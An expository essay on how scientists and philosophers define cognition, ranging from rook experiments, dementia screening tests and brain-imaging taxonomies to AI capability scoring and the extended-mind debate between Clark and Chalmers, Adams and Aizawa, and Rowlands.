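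The theory assumes that each trial produces an internal signal whose strength varies randomly along a normal (bell-shaped) curve, and that a person says yes when the signal is above some cut-off. Adding a light shifts the whole curve upwards. Half of the signals on blank trials exceed Ana's cut-off, so it is at the middle of that curve. On trials with a light, 84% of the signals exceed it, so it is one standard deviation below the middle of that curve. The two curves are therefore one standard deviation apart. Ben's cut-off is one standard deviation above the middle of the blank curve and at the middle of the light curve, so his curves are also one standard deviation apart.

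Ana and Ben see the light equally well, but Ben is more cautious about saying yes. The distance between the curves measures perception, and the cut-off reflects what Brainard calls a cognitive decision criterion.

Brainard describes the method's limits. It measures whether people can tell two things apart, not how either of them looks. Asking people directly how things look gives results that vary with the instructions. Neither approach has been entirely satisfactory with complex, natural scenes, and Brainard leaves open whether this means perception and cognition cannot be separated or only that the experiments need to improve.

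Barton and Barrett suspect that vision and cognition cannot be separated, and that it may make no sense to ask which functions are visual and which are cognitive. Connections from the visual system run through much of the primate cortex, including parts of the frontal lobes. Visual areas beyond the first stage of cortical processing also take part in attention, working memory and processing numbers. This evidence is a problem for anyone who hopes to assign vision and cognition to separate brain areas. It is less of a problem for Brainard's method, which separates two quantities in people's behaviour and could still do so if one brain area contributed to both.

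Whether cognition includes emotion also affects what a claim means. "Anxiety impairs cognition" is an ordinary hypothesis in the narrow sense, but in the broad sense anxiety is part of cognition, so the sentence would have to mean that one part of cognition interferes with another. The article *Mind the mind* describes an imaginary meeting where a neuroscientist, a psychologist and a philosopher agree to include cognition in their joint research. The neuroscientist assumes that cognition excludes emotion and is confused when the philosopher proposes to study emotions as part of it.

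### The rooks and the worm

Christopher Bird and Nathan Emery ran the experiment that North mentioned. Yong (2009), in *Confirming Aesop*, reported that they gave four captive rooks a pile of stones and a tube of water with a worm floating out of reach. All four birds raised the water with stones and got the worm, two on their first attempt. *How Do Children Solve Aesop's Fable?*, a later study of the same task, reports that the rooks also chose large stones over small ones and preferred to drop them into water rather than sawdust. Bird said in a University of Cambridge statement that members of the crow family "in many ways rival the great apes in their physical intelligence".

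Whether the rooks used cognition depends heavily on the definition:

- **Byrne, Mather and Suddendorf** should all say yes, because the birds took in information and used it. They would say the same of a rat that presses a lever for food.
- **Chittka** counts spontaneous new solutions to problems with objects as cognition, so the two birds that succeeded at once have a good claim.
- **Webb's** answer depends on how the birds chose. A rook that looked ahead from the stone to the rising water to the worm was using a model. A rook that dropped stones into tubes because this had paid off before was not.
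- **Bayne** would want to know whether the birds could recombine their representations of stones, water and worms, and think about them in their absence. Success at the task does not answer this.

In Bayne and colleagues, Heyes says the rooks were "undoubtedly" using cognition in the liberal sense, but were no more likely than lever-pressing rats to be using it in the conservative sense, which requires reasoning. Heyes concludes that either all reinforcement learning involves reasoning, which would be an eccentric view, or the paper was published in a prestigious journal, *Current Biology*, because somebody confused the two senses.

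The argument depends on the assumption that the rooks' performance was reinforcement learning, which some evidence supports. Discover magazine reported that the same birds had already used stones as tools to collapse a platform, so dropping stones may have had a high stored value before they saw the worm. Each stone also brought the worm visibly closer, which may have been rewarding in itself. But the birds had not used stones to raise water before, and two of them needed no practice. Heyes's dilemma also leaves out the possibility that the rooks reasoned and the rats did not.

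Later experiments have not settled which explanation is right, even for closely related birds. *Using the Aesop's Fable Paradigm to Investigate Causal Understanding of Water Displacement* (Jelbert, Taylor and colleagues, 2014) found that New Caledonian crows preferred water to sand, sinking objects to floating ones, solid objects to hollow ones, and high water levels to low ones. The crows failed when they had to consider the width of the tube or use a U-shaped apparatus with counter-intuitive causal cues. *Modifications to the Aesop's Fable Paradigm Change New Caledonian Crow Performances* (Logan, Jelbert and colleagues, 2014) found that, when the tasks were changed, crows could solve a U-tube task and distinguish between tubes holding different volumes of water. Logan and colleagues still wrote that very little was known about the cognition behind such performances.

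A cleverer test used kea, a New Zealand parrot. The review *Recent developments in parrot cognition* reports that kea preferred water to sand, but they might have learned to associate water with reward. The experimenters therefore offered two tubes of water. One had a hole just above the waterline, so the water leaked out as soon as it rose. The other had a hole high enough for the bird to get the food before the water leaked out. A bird that looked ahead should have chosen the tube with the higher hole, but the kea did not do so consistently. This kind of test could separate Webb's two kinds of control, though the kea result does not show how rooks solve the original problem.

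Clayton, who has worked on the water task with Eurasian jays, thinks a combination of cognitive and associative processes best explains the results. If so, neither side in the argument over whether the task is cognitive is quite right.

Heyes offers no evidence about why the editors accepted the rook paper, so the claim that confusion helped it get accepted is conjecture. The claim is also in slight tension with Heyes's view that the word "cognition" contributes little to science. If confusion did help the paper, the word can affect which findings get attention, even if no explanation depends on it.

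### How common is each use?

Eleven invited opinions can show that a range of uses exists, but not how common each one is. The selection was also uneven, since many contributors study animals and none wrote as a clinician or a linguist. They were answering an editor who had just raised the question of rooks and plants, and the definitions people give on reflection may differ from how they use the word in their own papers.

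No published survey seems to have asked a large sample of scientists how they use "cognition". The closest is *Where Is Ethology Heading?* (Bueno-Guerra, 2021), which sent questionnaires to animal behaviour researchers. Thirty-five of them rated the level of agreement on various concepts from 1 (little) to 3 (a lot). "Cognition" averaged 1.94, compared with 2.80 for evolutionary theory, 2.63 for associative learning and 1.46 for emotion. Bueno-Guerra put cognition in the group with the least agreement, though its score is close to the middle of the scale. The sample was small and came largely through personal and professional contacts, and the ratings show how much agreement respondents perceived, which may differ from the actual level.

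Abramson compared the definitions of cognition in eight introductory psychology textbooks, which at least show what researchers tell their students. One defines it as the mental activities associated with thinking, knowing, remembering and communication. Another includes sensation and perception, and a third defines it as information in the mind, which makes it something stored rather than an activity. Abramson also asked about 70 psychology students to define cognition and found no consensus. One student included feelings and desires, and another the ability to tell right from wrong. Abramson is a behaviourist who thinks the term is too broad, and the student exercise was informal, but readers can check the textbook definitions themselves.

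Researchers have studied two related words, "behaviour" and "representation", more carefully. Levitis, Lidicker and Freund (2009) surveyed 174 members of three scientific societies about the meaning of "behaviour", and according to Bueno-Guerra, none of their questions got a unanimous answer. *Investigating the concept of representation in the neural and psychological sciences* (2023) describes a survey of 736 psychologists, neuroscientists and philosophers that presented cases rather than asking for definitions. For example, it described a brain area that responds to faces and asked how far people agreed that the activity "represents" the face, "carries information", "responds" and so on. Answers varied little between disciplines, but people seemed unsure what counted as a representation and preferred plainer causal descriptions such as "responds".

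The same method would suit "cognition". Researchers could say whether they would apply the word to edge detection, to a habit or to the rooks, without having to define it on the spot. Gémard, writing for a French, Belgian and British team, has asked about the concept directly, inviting researchers in fields from toxicology to psychology to complete an anonymous ten-minute survey on how they understand and study cognition. The team does not seem to have published any results yet.

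## How do clinicians and neuroscientists measure cognition?

A doctor who suspects dementia needs to know which abilities to test and how low a score counts as impaired, but doesn't need a definition that covers every cognitive process. Clinicians and neuroscientists therefore work with lists of abilities and tests for each one. These operational definitions are the most precise in daily use, but each covers only part of cognition, such as memory for a list of words.

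### The six domains of DSM-5

The American Psychiatric Association's diagnostic manual, DSM-5, divides cognition into six domains: complex attention, executive function (including planning and self-control), learning and memory, language, perceptual-motor function, and social cognition. Some clinicians divide it differently. *Current Status of Cognitive Remediation for Psychiatric Disorders*, a review of treatments that train patients' cognitive abilities, says there is "no single taxonomy upon which all agree".

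Social cognition, which includes recognising emotions and working out what other people think or want, is a recent addition. Hessen (2025), in *Mild cognitive impairment and neuropsychological examination*, explains that DSM-5 includes it because some brain conditions make people behave inappropriately towards others. Earlier criteria typically called this "personality change". Under DSM-5, a patient's tactless remarks could count as a cognitive symptom instead.

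DSM-5 does not prescribe tests, so researchers choose their own. *Evaluation of a research diagnostic algorithm for DSM-5 neurocognitive disorders* used several tests of perceptual-motor function, including a pegboard, which measures how quickly people can put pegs into holes. It used only one test of social cognition, in which people look at photographs of eyes and judge what the person is thinking or feeling.

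Clinicians compare a patient's scores with those of people of similar age, education and cultural background. According to Hessen, people with mild neurocognitive disorder typically score between one and two standard deviations below the mean, and people with major neurocognitive disorder, which includes dementia, score two or more below. If the comparison group has a mean of 50 on a word-recall test and a standard deviation of 10, a patient who scores 35 is (50 − 35) / 10 = 1.5 standard deviations below the mean, and about 93% of the group score higher.

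The diagnosis also depends on how well the person manages daily life. *A retrospective classification of diagnoses in terms of DSM-5* quotes the criteria for the major disorder, which require that the deficits interfere with "independence in everyday activities". In the mild disorder, the person still copes independently. Two people with the same test scores can therefore get different diagnoses if only one can still pay bills without help.

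Researchers who apply DSM-5 also differ on which low test scores indicate impairment. A patient might score 1.6 standard deviations below the mean on one memory test and exactly average on everything else. *Development of a picture‐based tool for subjective deficits in cognition and ADLs* would classify this patient as impaired, because it requires only one score that low. *Prevalence of DSM-5 mild and major neurocognitive disorder in India* would not, because it requires low scores in at least two domains. Hessen favours requiring two low scores within one domain, which would also classify this patient as normal.

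The stricter rules exist because healthy people who take several tests often score low on at least one. About 16% of people score more than one standard deviation below the mean on any given test. If someone took ten unrelated tests, the chance of at least one such score would be 1 − 0.84¹⁰, or more than 80%. Real test scores are correlated, so the true chance is lower, but Hessen reports that single low scores are common in healthy adults. In one study Hessen cites, fewer than 5% of healthy older adults had two or more low scores in the same domain.

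### A ten-minute test

Doctors often begin with a short screening test. One of the most widely used is the Montreal Cognitive Assessment, or MoCA, which takes about ten minutes and is scored out of 30.

| Part | What the person does | Points |
|---|---|---|
| Visuospatial and executive | Joins numbers and letters in alternating order, copies a cube, draws a clock | 5 |
| Naming | Names three pictured animals | 3 |
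| Attention | Repeats digits, taps at a target letter, keeps subtracting 7 | 6 |
| Language | Repeats sentences, lists words that begin with a given letter | 3 |
| Abstraction | Says what two things have in common | 2 |
| Delayed recall | Recalls five words heard earlier | 5 |
| Orientation | Gives the date and place | 6 |

Suppose Vera remembers only two of the five words, makes a one-point mistake in the subtraction, and copies the cube badly. She loses 3 + 1 + 1 = 5 points and scores 25. The usual cut-off is 26, so her doctor would send her for more tests. But *Neuronal Biomarkers and Micronutrient Status in Adults with Mild Cognitive Impairment* describes a rule that adds a point for people with less than 12 years of education. If Vera left school at 14, she scores 26 and passes. Some researchers recommend a cut-off of 23, which she would pass even without the extra point.

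*Screening for Mild Cognitive Impairment in the Preoperative Setting* summarises the original validation study, in which 90% of people with mild cognitive impairment scored 25 or below and 87% of people without it scored higher. Hessen puts the worldwide prevalence of mild cognitive impairment in people over 65 at 23.7%. If these figures held in a group of 1,000 people over 65, the test would flag 213 of the 237 with impairment and 99 of the 763 without it, so about a third of those flagged would not be impaired.

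Malek-Ahmadi and Nikkhahmanesh (2024), in *Meta-analysis of Montreal cognitive assessment diagnostic accuracy in amnestic mild cognitive impairment*, note that lower cut-offs may produce fewer false positives, though they can also miss more people who are impaired. The right cut-off depends on who takes the test. For stroke patients, *Synergistic Effects of Aldehyde Dehydrogenase 2 Polymorphisms and Alcohol Consumption* gives cut-offs from 24/25 for people with at least seven years of education to 13/14 for people who cannot read.

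The Montreal Cognitive Assessment (MoCA) has no item for social cognition, so a patient whose main symptom is inappropriate behaviour might do well on it. Its cut-off score is used to identify impairment and doesn't define cognition. A person who scores 12 out of 30 still has cognition, which clinicians assume when they give the test.

### Two research lists

The US National Institute of Mental Health (NIMH) created the Research Domain Criteria (RDoC) so that researchers could study mental disorders through basic psychological functions instead of existing diagnoses. NIMH's *Definitions of the RDoC Domains and Constructs* divides human functioning into six domains. One is "cognitive systems", which contains attention, perception, declarative memory (memory for facts and events), language, cognitive control and working memory.

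NIMH defines the domain circularly, as the systems "responsible for various cognitive processes". Its definitions of the domain's parts are more useful. For example, it defines working memory as the active maintenance and flexible updating of information relevant to a goal or task, in a form that has limited capacity and resists interference. Experimenters can test each element of this definition, for instance by adding distractions or giving people more items to remember.

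The domain includes perception but not emotion or motor control, so it matches neither the narrow nor the broad sense of "cognition". NIMH puts learning from reward in a different domain, for responses to positive situations, although it describes such learning as a way of acquiring information. Social processes also have their own domain, yet NIMH distinguishes social communication from "other cognitive systems", which implies that social communication is a cognitive system too.

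The Cognitive Atlas, led by the Stanford psychologist Russell Poldrack, is a collaborative database of mental processes and the tasks used to study them. *The cognitive atlas* (2011) introduced the project and argued that neuroscientists who want to map mental processes onto the brain need a systematic account of which processes exist and how they relate to experimental tasks. In one version of the "n-back" task, a person sees a series of letters and presses a button when a letter matches the one two steps earlier. Researchers use this task to study working memory, but it also requires seeing the letters, comparing them and moving a finger.

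*Comprehensive decoding mental processes from Web repositories of functional brain images* reports that the Cognitive Atlas contains more than 800 concepts and 700 tasks. The Atlas's *Concept Categories* lists 116 concepts under learning and memory, 97 under perception, 33 under emotion, 14 under social function and 10 under action. These numbers partly reflect what contributors chose to enter, so they are poor evidence that the mind has more kinds of memory than of action.

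| Scheme | Perception | Motor control | Social abilities | Emotion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DSM-5 domains | Yes | Partly, as perceptual-motor function | Yes | Only recognising it |
| MoCA | Partly, through drawing and naming | Only as needed for drawing and tapping | No | No |
| RDoC "cognitive systems" | Yes | No, a separate domain | No, a separate domain | No, mostly in separate domains |
| Cognitive Atlas | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

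A shared list of names does not guarantee that researchers measure the same thing. *Apples and oranges* points out that two studies can use the same task name but compare different conditions. It proposes building the list from the details of the tasks, because researchers can agree on which pictures and instructions a study used even when they disagree about what "attention" is.

### Why brain imaging does not settle the list

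Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) tracks changes in blood oxygen that accompany neural activity. It shows that one brain region takes part in many tasks and that one task uses many regions, so researchers cannot settle the list of cognitive abilities by counting regions.

*A data-driven latent variable approach to validating the research domain criteria framework* (Quah, Jo and colleagues, 2025) tested RDoC against 84 brain maps from 19 studies with 6,192 participants. Each map showed how strongly 347 parts of the brain responded during a task. The study used factor analysis, which looks for a small number of patterns that can be combined to approximate all the maps. If RDoC's domains matched divisions in the brain, the maps from cognitive tasks should share a pattern that other maps lack.

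Quah and colleagues built their models from 37 of the maps, chosen to represent the domains more evenly. In the model that fitted best overall, 35 of the 37 maps shared one general pattern, regardless of domain. The other two came from tasks in which people pressed a button when they heard a sound. The maps from cognitive tasks were also spread across several more specific patterns, while those from movement tasks mostly followed one. The researchers suggest splitting the cognitive domain into separate domains for functions such as attention and working memory.

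The general pattern is not evidence of a single process called cognition. It included much of the visual cortex, probably because most of the tasks used pictures or text. Quah and colleagues also report that their best model did not fit especially well, and that a model without the general pattern did better on measures that penalise complexity.

The result of such an analysis also depends on the method. *Revealing Relationships Among Cognitive Functions Using Functional Connectivity* used two methods to group cognitive functions by their relations in the brain, and each produced six groups. Four groups were roughly the same in both sets, but the other two were "language" and "self and others" with one method and "concept processing" and "memory" with the other. Neither set matches the six cognitive domains in DSM-5.

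The number of brain regions that appear active depends on how long researchers scan. *Deficient approaches to human neuroimaging* describes an experiment in which a few people each did 100 runs of a simple visual task over about ten scanning sessions. With the usual five to ten runs, only a small part of the brain appeared active, but the active area generally kept growing as the researchers added runs. A blank area on a brain map may therefore mean only that the scan was too short.

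Imaging also cannot show which brain activity counts as cognitive. *How we understand cognition*, a working definition from the German research centre Forschungszentrum Jülich, identifies cognitive processes in mammals with complex patterns of firing neurons. But neurons also fire during reflexes, which the centre distinguishes from cognition by what the processing does rather than by the pattern of firing.

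### Should neuroscientists drop the old categories?

Some neuroscientists think the categories themselves are the problem. Pessoa, Medina and Desfilis (2022), in *Refocusing neuroscience*, call terms such as perception, cognition, emotion and attention "epistemically sterile", meaning that they produce little knowledge. One of their examples is the amygdala, which many textbooks treat as part of an "emotional brain". Part of the amygdala is connected with all the main divisions of the pallium, the region that includes the cortex and hippocampus. They conclude that the amygdala contributes to emotion, cognition and action. They would rather study how circuits across the whole brain change as an animal behaves naturally.

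The anatomy is good evidence against assigning each category its own brain region, but weaker evidence against the categories themselves. It is still useful to distinguish arithmetic from chess even though one computer chip can run a calculator and a chess program.

*The Brain–Cognitive Behavior Problem* (Buzsáki, 2020) describes attempts to find out which mental process or behaviour goes with theta, a rhythm produced by the hippocampus. Endre Grastyán, who studied cats, linked theta to turning attention towards something new, while Cornelius Vanderwolf, who studied rats, linked it to voluntary movement. When Buzsáki and others tried to show that theta could occur without movement, critics replied that the animal was planning to move. Nobody could say what neural mechanism planning involved, so the experiments could not settle the matter. After fifty years and hundreds of experiments, researchers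 still had no agreed term for what theta accompanies.

Buzsáki wrote most of this paper in 2001, when a journal rejected it. He proposed that neuroscientists derive a new vocabulary from recordings of large groups of neurons. In the 2020 introduction, he still supports such recording but accepts that technology alone will not be enough.

Poeppel and Adolfi (2020), in *Against the Epistemological Primacy of the Hardware*, reply that Buzsáki is attacking everyday words which good psychologists have already broken down into smaller parts. Researchers who study speech look for brain responses to units such as syllables and phonemes (the sounds that distinguish words), rather than for "language" as a whole. They have independent evidence for these units from language learning, brain injury and comparisons between languages. Poeppel and Adolfi also doubt that anyone can work from the brain alone.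 For example, barn owls have neurons that receive signals through axons of systematically different lengths. This arrangement would be hard to interpret without knowing that owls locate prey by the difference in when a sound reaches each ear.

The owl is a strong example of how neuroscientists can use knowledge of behaviour to decide what to look for. But language is an unusually favourable case, because linguists had already analysed it in great detail. Poeppel and Adolfi admit that matching psychological units to neural ones remains very difficult. Their reply supports precise terms such as "syllable" much more than broad ones such as "cognition".

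### Using human ability lists to score AI

AI researchers have used these lists to measure their systems. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) defines artificial general intelligence as AI that matches or exceeds the "cognitive versatility and proficiency" of a well-educated adult. It takes ten abilities from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a model of human intelligence based on test scores, and weights them equally. GPT-4 (2023) scored 27% and GPT-5 (2025) scored 57%. GPT-5 got full marks for two of the abilities and zero for long-term memory storage.

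Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind offer a newer list, which divides general intelligence into ten faculties. They propose comparing AI systems with people on each. *Measuring progress toward AGI* (Burnell and Kelly, 2026) lists perception, attention, memory, reasoning and social cognition among the ten, along with metacognition, the ability to monitor one's own thinking.

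Such scores show how well a system does on tasks for which people need certain abilities, and where it is weak, but they don't show that it does the tasks as people do. Psychologists can infer a person's wider abilities from a few tests because they know how scores on different tasks correlate in people, but those correlations may be different in machines. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) adds that the 2025 definition leaves unclear whether it is enough for a system to perform well when prompted.

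A low score doesn't show that a system lacks cognition either. A person with severe amnesia might also score close to zero on storing new memories, and a doctor would call their cognition impaired rather than absent. Whether an AI system has cognition depends on the definition. The MeSH definition requires an organism, so it would exclude even a machine with a perfect score.

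## Can philosophers state what all and only cognitive processes share?

Philosophers have proposed several marks of the cognitive, but none has won general acceptance. Most state either what every cognitive process must have or what is enough to make a process cognitive, but not both.

The search for what all and only cognitive processes share began in earnest with a dispute about where cognition happens. If someone adds up a long bill on paper, everyone agrees that the person is calculating, but they disagree about whether the writing is part of the calculation or only helps it along. A list of typical cognitive processes can't settle this, because calculation is on the list either way.

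### Otto's notebook

Clark and Chalmers (1998) begin *The extended mind* with the video game Tetris, in which players turn falling shapes to fit them into gaps. They compare three players judging whether a shape will fit. The first rotates the shape in their mind's eye. The second presses a button that rotates it on the screen. The third lives in the future and has a brain implant that rotates shapes as fast as the computer does.

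Clark and Chalmers think the implant's rotation is as cognitive as ordinary mental rotation. The button sets off the same kind of computation as the implant, so if one counts as part of cognition, the other should too. An opponent can't just object that only the implant is inside the skull, because the two sides disagree about whether that matters.

David Kirsh and Paul Maglio found that real players often use the button to rotate a shape and see whether it fits, before they have decided where to put it. Clark and Chalmers cite their estimate that turning a shape by 90 degrees on the screen takes about 300 milliseconds, including 200 to select the button, while doing it mentally takes about 1,000.

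Clark and Chalmers generalise from such cases to what philosophers now call the parity principle: if part of the world does something that people would readily call cognitive if it happened in the head, then it is part of a cognitive process.

The paper's most famous example applies the same idea to beliefs. Inga hears about an exhibition at the Museum of Modern Art in New York, remembers that the museum is on 53rd Street, and goes there. Otto has Alzheimer's disease, so he writes down what he learns in a notebook that he carries everywhere. He hears about the exhibition, looks up the address and goes to 53rd Street too. The argument then runs as follows:

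1. Inga believed that the museum was on 53rd Street even before she thought about it, because the information was in her memory, ready to guide her actions.
2. What makes this information a belief is the role it plays in guiding what she does.
3. The entry in Otto's notebook plays the same role for Otto.
4. The differences between the two cases, such as the notebook's being outside Otto's body, are superficial.
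5. Otto therefore believed that the museum was on 53rd Street before he looked it up, and his belief was partly in the notebook.

Clark and Chalmers reject the objection that Otto believed only that the address was in his notebook. They think this adds a pointless step to the explanation, since nobody would say that Inga went to 53rd Street because she believed that the address was in her memory. They also imagine a twin of Otto whose notebook wrongly gives 51st Street. The two men are physically identical from the skin inwards, but they walk to different streets, and the simplest explanation is that they have different beliefs.

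Other objections dispute the fourth step. One is that Otto could lose his notebook, but alcohol or a surgeon could also interfere with Inga's memory. Another is that Otto has to read the entry, whereas Inga just remembers. Clark and Chalmers reply that the Terminator in the films sees information from his memory displayed in front of him and still seems to be remembering it.

Clark and Chalmers do not claim that Otto believes everything he could look up. His notebook has four features that most sources of information lack: he rarely acts without consulting it when it is relevant, it is easy to use, he trusts what he finds in it, and he consciously accepted each entry when he wrote it down. They are unsure whether the last feature is necessary, because people may acquire some beliefs without consciously accepting them.

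These features help to decide whether the notebook holds Otto's beliefs, but they are not a general account of what makes a process cognitive. Clark and Chalmers also decline to argue about what "belief" normally means. They say the word ought to cover Otto's case because the wider notion explains more and is closer to a natural kind. Critics could challenge this by showing that a narrower notion explains more.

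### Underived content and causal mechanisms

Adams and Aizawa (2001), in *The bounds of cognition*, agree that being inside the skull is not what makes a process cognitive. They think cognition could extend outside the body, as digestion does in spiders that inject enzymes into their prey, but they argue that it doesn't when people use ordinary tools. To show this, they propose two conditions that every cognitive process must meet, neither of which concerns location.

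Their first condition is that cognition involves underived content. The words in Otto's notebook mean something only because English speakers follow certain conventions, whereas Inga's memory of the address is about 53rd Street without any such convention. Philosophers disagree about what gives a memory its meaning. On Fred Dretske's theory, roughly, an internal state means that something is present if the state's function in the system is to indicate this.

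Some philosophers doubt that any content is underived. Daniel Dennett has at times suggested that people have beliefs because others can interpret them as having beliefs. Adams and Aizawa answer that if Mike's thoughts get their content from Ike's interpretation, then Ike's interpretation must have content too, which it would have to get from a third person's interpretation, and so on. They conclude that somebody's thoughts must have content of their own, and that Mike's might too.

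The second condition is that cognition consists of particular kinds of causal process. Adams and Aizawa argue that mature sciences group things by their underlying causes, not by how they look. For example, some biologists in the late nineteenth century thought they had seen a mother pass acquired characteristics to her offspring, when she had only infected them with a disease before birth. Inheritance and infection can look alike but work through different mechanisms.

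By the same reasoning, two systems can behave alike even if only one of them is thinking. Adams and Aizawa imagine a computer that converses like a person by looking up replies in a list of every possible sensible conversation. They deny that this process is cognitive, because it differs so much from what goes on in a person.

Human memory also follows some regular patterns. People tend to recall the first and last items on a list better than those in the middle, and they remember more when they can group items into chunks. Nothing suggests that the entries in Otto's notebook follow these patterns. Other memory aids, such as photo albums, address books and strings tied around fingers, have even less in common. Adams and Aizawa therefore doubt that scientists will find interesting laws that cover both memory and its aids.

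Otto's notebook fails both tests. The entries have only derived content, so Adams and Aizawa deny that they are beliefs or memories. Otto also has to pick up the notebook, find the page and read it, while Inga uses an ability that Otto has lost. Adams and Aizawa accept that Otto's brain carries out cognitive processes while he reads, and deny only that the notebook is part of them.

They reach a similar conclusion about the button in Tetris. The shapes on the screen are the ones the player has to fit together, not representations of them. Pressing the button changes how electrons hit the screen, which is unlike anything that happens in the brain during mental rotation.

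Adams and Aizawa also object that Clark and Chalmers treat a tool as part of a person's cognition because the two are closely connected. In *Defending the Bounds of Cognition*, they call this mistake the "coupling-constitution fallacy" and joke that, for Clark, a pencil thinks that 2 + 2 = 4 because it is coupled to a mathematician. In a thermostat, for example, the expansion of a metal strip controls the heating and responds to it, but the expansion takes place only in the strip.

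### Must every part have underived content?

In a reply published alongside that essay, Clark agrees that pencils don't think, but adds that a single neuron in a monkey's visual cortex doesn't think either, even though it is part of the monkey's cognitive system. For Clark, the argument was always about whether the notebook is part of a larger cognitive system, not whether it is cognitive by itself.

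This matters for the first condition, because Adams and Aizawa do not require every part of a cognitive process to have underived content. In 2001 they admitted that it was unclear how much of each process must have it. If people think in something like a language, for example, that language might contain the equivalent of punctuation marks, which have no content. Clark took this as a concession that allowed the notebook to be part of a cognitive process. Adams and Aizawa replied that they had meant something narrower, and that a process with no underived content is not cognitive.

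Clark replies that the answer then depends on which process one examines. When Otto looks up the address, the whole process includes his wish to see the exhibition and his understanding of the words, and these have underived content if anything does. The notebook lacks such content only if one considers it apart from Otto. A part need not have every property that the whole must have. For example, a moral agent must be able to think about the good of others, but no single part of the agent's brain needs that ability.

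Clark also imagines Martians who can store exact images of pages they have seen and read them later. The images contain conventional writing, yet Clark thinks most people would count them as part of a Martian's memory, even before the Martian reads them. If so, only a prejudice in favour of what is inside the skin and skull would make people treat Otto's notebook differently.

Adams and Aizawa discuss another of Clark's examples there, not the Martians. In it, someone solves a problem by imagining overlapping circles that stand for sets. Overlapping circles on paper have their meaning by convention, but Adams and Aizawa argue that a mental image of them need not. People could not have had mental images of cars before anyone invented cars, but nobody decided by convention that those images would be about cars.

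The same distinction offers a possible answer about the Martians. The state in a Martian's brain represents a page of writing, perhaps without relying on any convention, whereas Otto's notebook is a page of writing. But this difference doesn't seem to explain why the Martian remembers the address and Otto doesn't, because both have to read conventional words to get it.

Clark seems to have the stronger argument here. A cognitive process could include the notebook and still meet the requirement that it contain some underived content. To exclude the notebook, Adams and Aizawa need the stronger claim that every substantial part of the process must contain some underived content, and they have given little argument for it.

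### Do human mechanisms set the standard?

Adams and Aizawa's second condition could still exclude the notebook, but it is incomplete. They compare cognitive science to the study of the planets before Newton discovered gravity, and admit they can say relatively little about which mechanisms are cognitive. They are confident that Otto's page-turning is too different from Inga's remembering to count as cognitive, but they don't say how similar a process has to be.

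A very strict standard for memory will exclude too much. A Martian might recall every item on a list equally well, whatever its position, and never benefit from grouping items, but it would be odd to conclude that the Martian had no memory. If the standard is loose, so that memory is any process that stores information and later uses it to guide action, then Otto and his notebook together seem to meet it. Adams and Aizawa need a standard somewhere in between, and a reason for choosing it other than that it excludes Otto.

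In one of their own examples, chess grandmasters consider very few possible moves, while the strongest programs of the time considered millions or billions. They conclude that the two processes are of different kinds. This is plausible for chess, but the example doesn't show whether the programs think differently from people or don't think at all.

Clark makes two further objections. First, he argues that scientists sometimes find laws that cover very different things. Similar mathematical laws describe the sizes of cities, the frequencies of words and avalanches in piles of sand, so nobody should rule out laws that cover both brains and notebooks. Second, he argues that cognition inside the head may be a mixture of unrelated processes. For example, the visual processing that guides movement may differ greatly from the processing that lets someone see consciously.

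Adams and Aizawa reply that Clark has not produced any law of cognition that applies to brains and tools together, and that they are judging by the available evidence. They accept that the brain contains many different cognitive processes. But brain tissue can develop into only a limited range of structures, whereas people can make tools out of almost anything.

That is a good reason to doubt that there will be a science of tools in general. It is a weaker objection to Clark and Chalmers's claim about Otto, because they never said that every tool is part of someone's mind. Clark stresses that they argued only that some easily imaginable cases would count.

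Some of the evidence in *Defending the Bounds of Cognition* is also out of date. Adams and Aizawa argued that the brain must process information differently from devices such as cell phones and personal computers, because it could process language and recognise faces in varying conditions and they could not. Phones and computers can now do both. Adams and Aizawa could reply that the devices still use different mechanisms, but they would have to show this by examining the mechanisms rather than infer it from what the devices can't do.

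### Rowlands's four conditions

In *Extended cognition and the mark of the cognitive*, Rowlands (2009) accepts that supporters of extended cognition need a mark of the cognitive. Rowlands uses "cognition" in the broad sense and takes the mark from David Marr's theory of vision. Marr was trying to explain processes inside the head, so critics can't accuse Rowlands of choosing a theory designed to support extended cognition.

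In Marr's theory, the visual system starts with a retinal image that contains little information. It turns this image into a sketch of edges and textures, then into one that also includes larger structures and boundaries, and so on. Rowlands finds four conditions in this kind of explanation. Three come from the theory itself, and the fourth is one that any such process needs. The table applies them to Marr's theory and to Otto.

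| Condition | Marr's visual system | Otto and his notebook |
|---|---|---|
| The process manipulates and transforms structures that carry information | It turns the image on the retina into a sketch of edges and textures | Otto writes, changes and reads the entries |
| Its proper function is to make information available, to the subject or to later processing, that was not available before or would not have been otherwise | Later stages can use information about edges | Otto can use an address that he would have forgotten |
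| It does this by producing a representational state in the subject | The sketch represents the scene, and can do so wrongly | Otto comes to believe that the museum is on 53rd Street |
| The process belongs to the subject of that state | It is part of one person's seeing | It has a regular place in Otto's life |

"Proper function" means what something is for, given its history. A heart is for pumping blood, even if it is failing. Rowlands's conditions therefore also cover processes that go wrong, such as a calculation that ends in the wrong answer. These processes are a problem for definitions of cognition as gaining knowledge.

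Rowlands's own example is an official in Peru who stores information in knots. The official has to remember only the code to recover any amount of information from the knots. According to *The Mark of the Cognitive* (Adams and Garrison, 2013), Rowlands later counted Otto's use of his notebook as cognitive processing too.

Rowlands's conditions favour extended cognition mainly because of the third, which requires the process to produce a state with underived content in the subject. Rowlands means this to satisfy Adams and Aizawa, but the steps leading to that state don't need underived content themselves. Since Otto's belief has underived content, the words in his notebook don't need it.

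Rowlands also doesn't require external processes to resemble internal ones, so it doesn't matter that Inga never turns any pages. On this view, people use external records because these records differ from memory. A knot or a written word stays the same for years, and people can pick it up and rearrange it.

Rowlands's conditions apply to processes, such as looking something up, and he says that a process entirely outside the body is never cognitive. The conditions therefore support the claim that Otto's remembering includes the notebook, but they do not establish Clark and Chalmers's claim that he has a belief stored in it while it is closed.

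Without the fourth condition, the mark would include too much, such as the processes inside a reflecting telescope. The telescope transforms images that carry information. Its function is to make information available, for instance about Saturn's rings, and it helps to produce a perception in the person who looks through it. Its processes therefore meet the first three conditions, but Rowlands says they aren't cognitive because they don't belong to anyone.

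Rowlands argues that whether a process belongs to someone doesn't depend only on whether it happens inside them. Suppose a patient's gut doesn't make enough enzymes, so surgeons route its contents through a machine that adds them. The digestion in the machine is still the patient's, because it breaks down food the patient has eaten and gives the patient energy. Similarly, Rowlands thinks a cognitive process belongs to a person when it is integrated into that person's psychological life in the right way.

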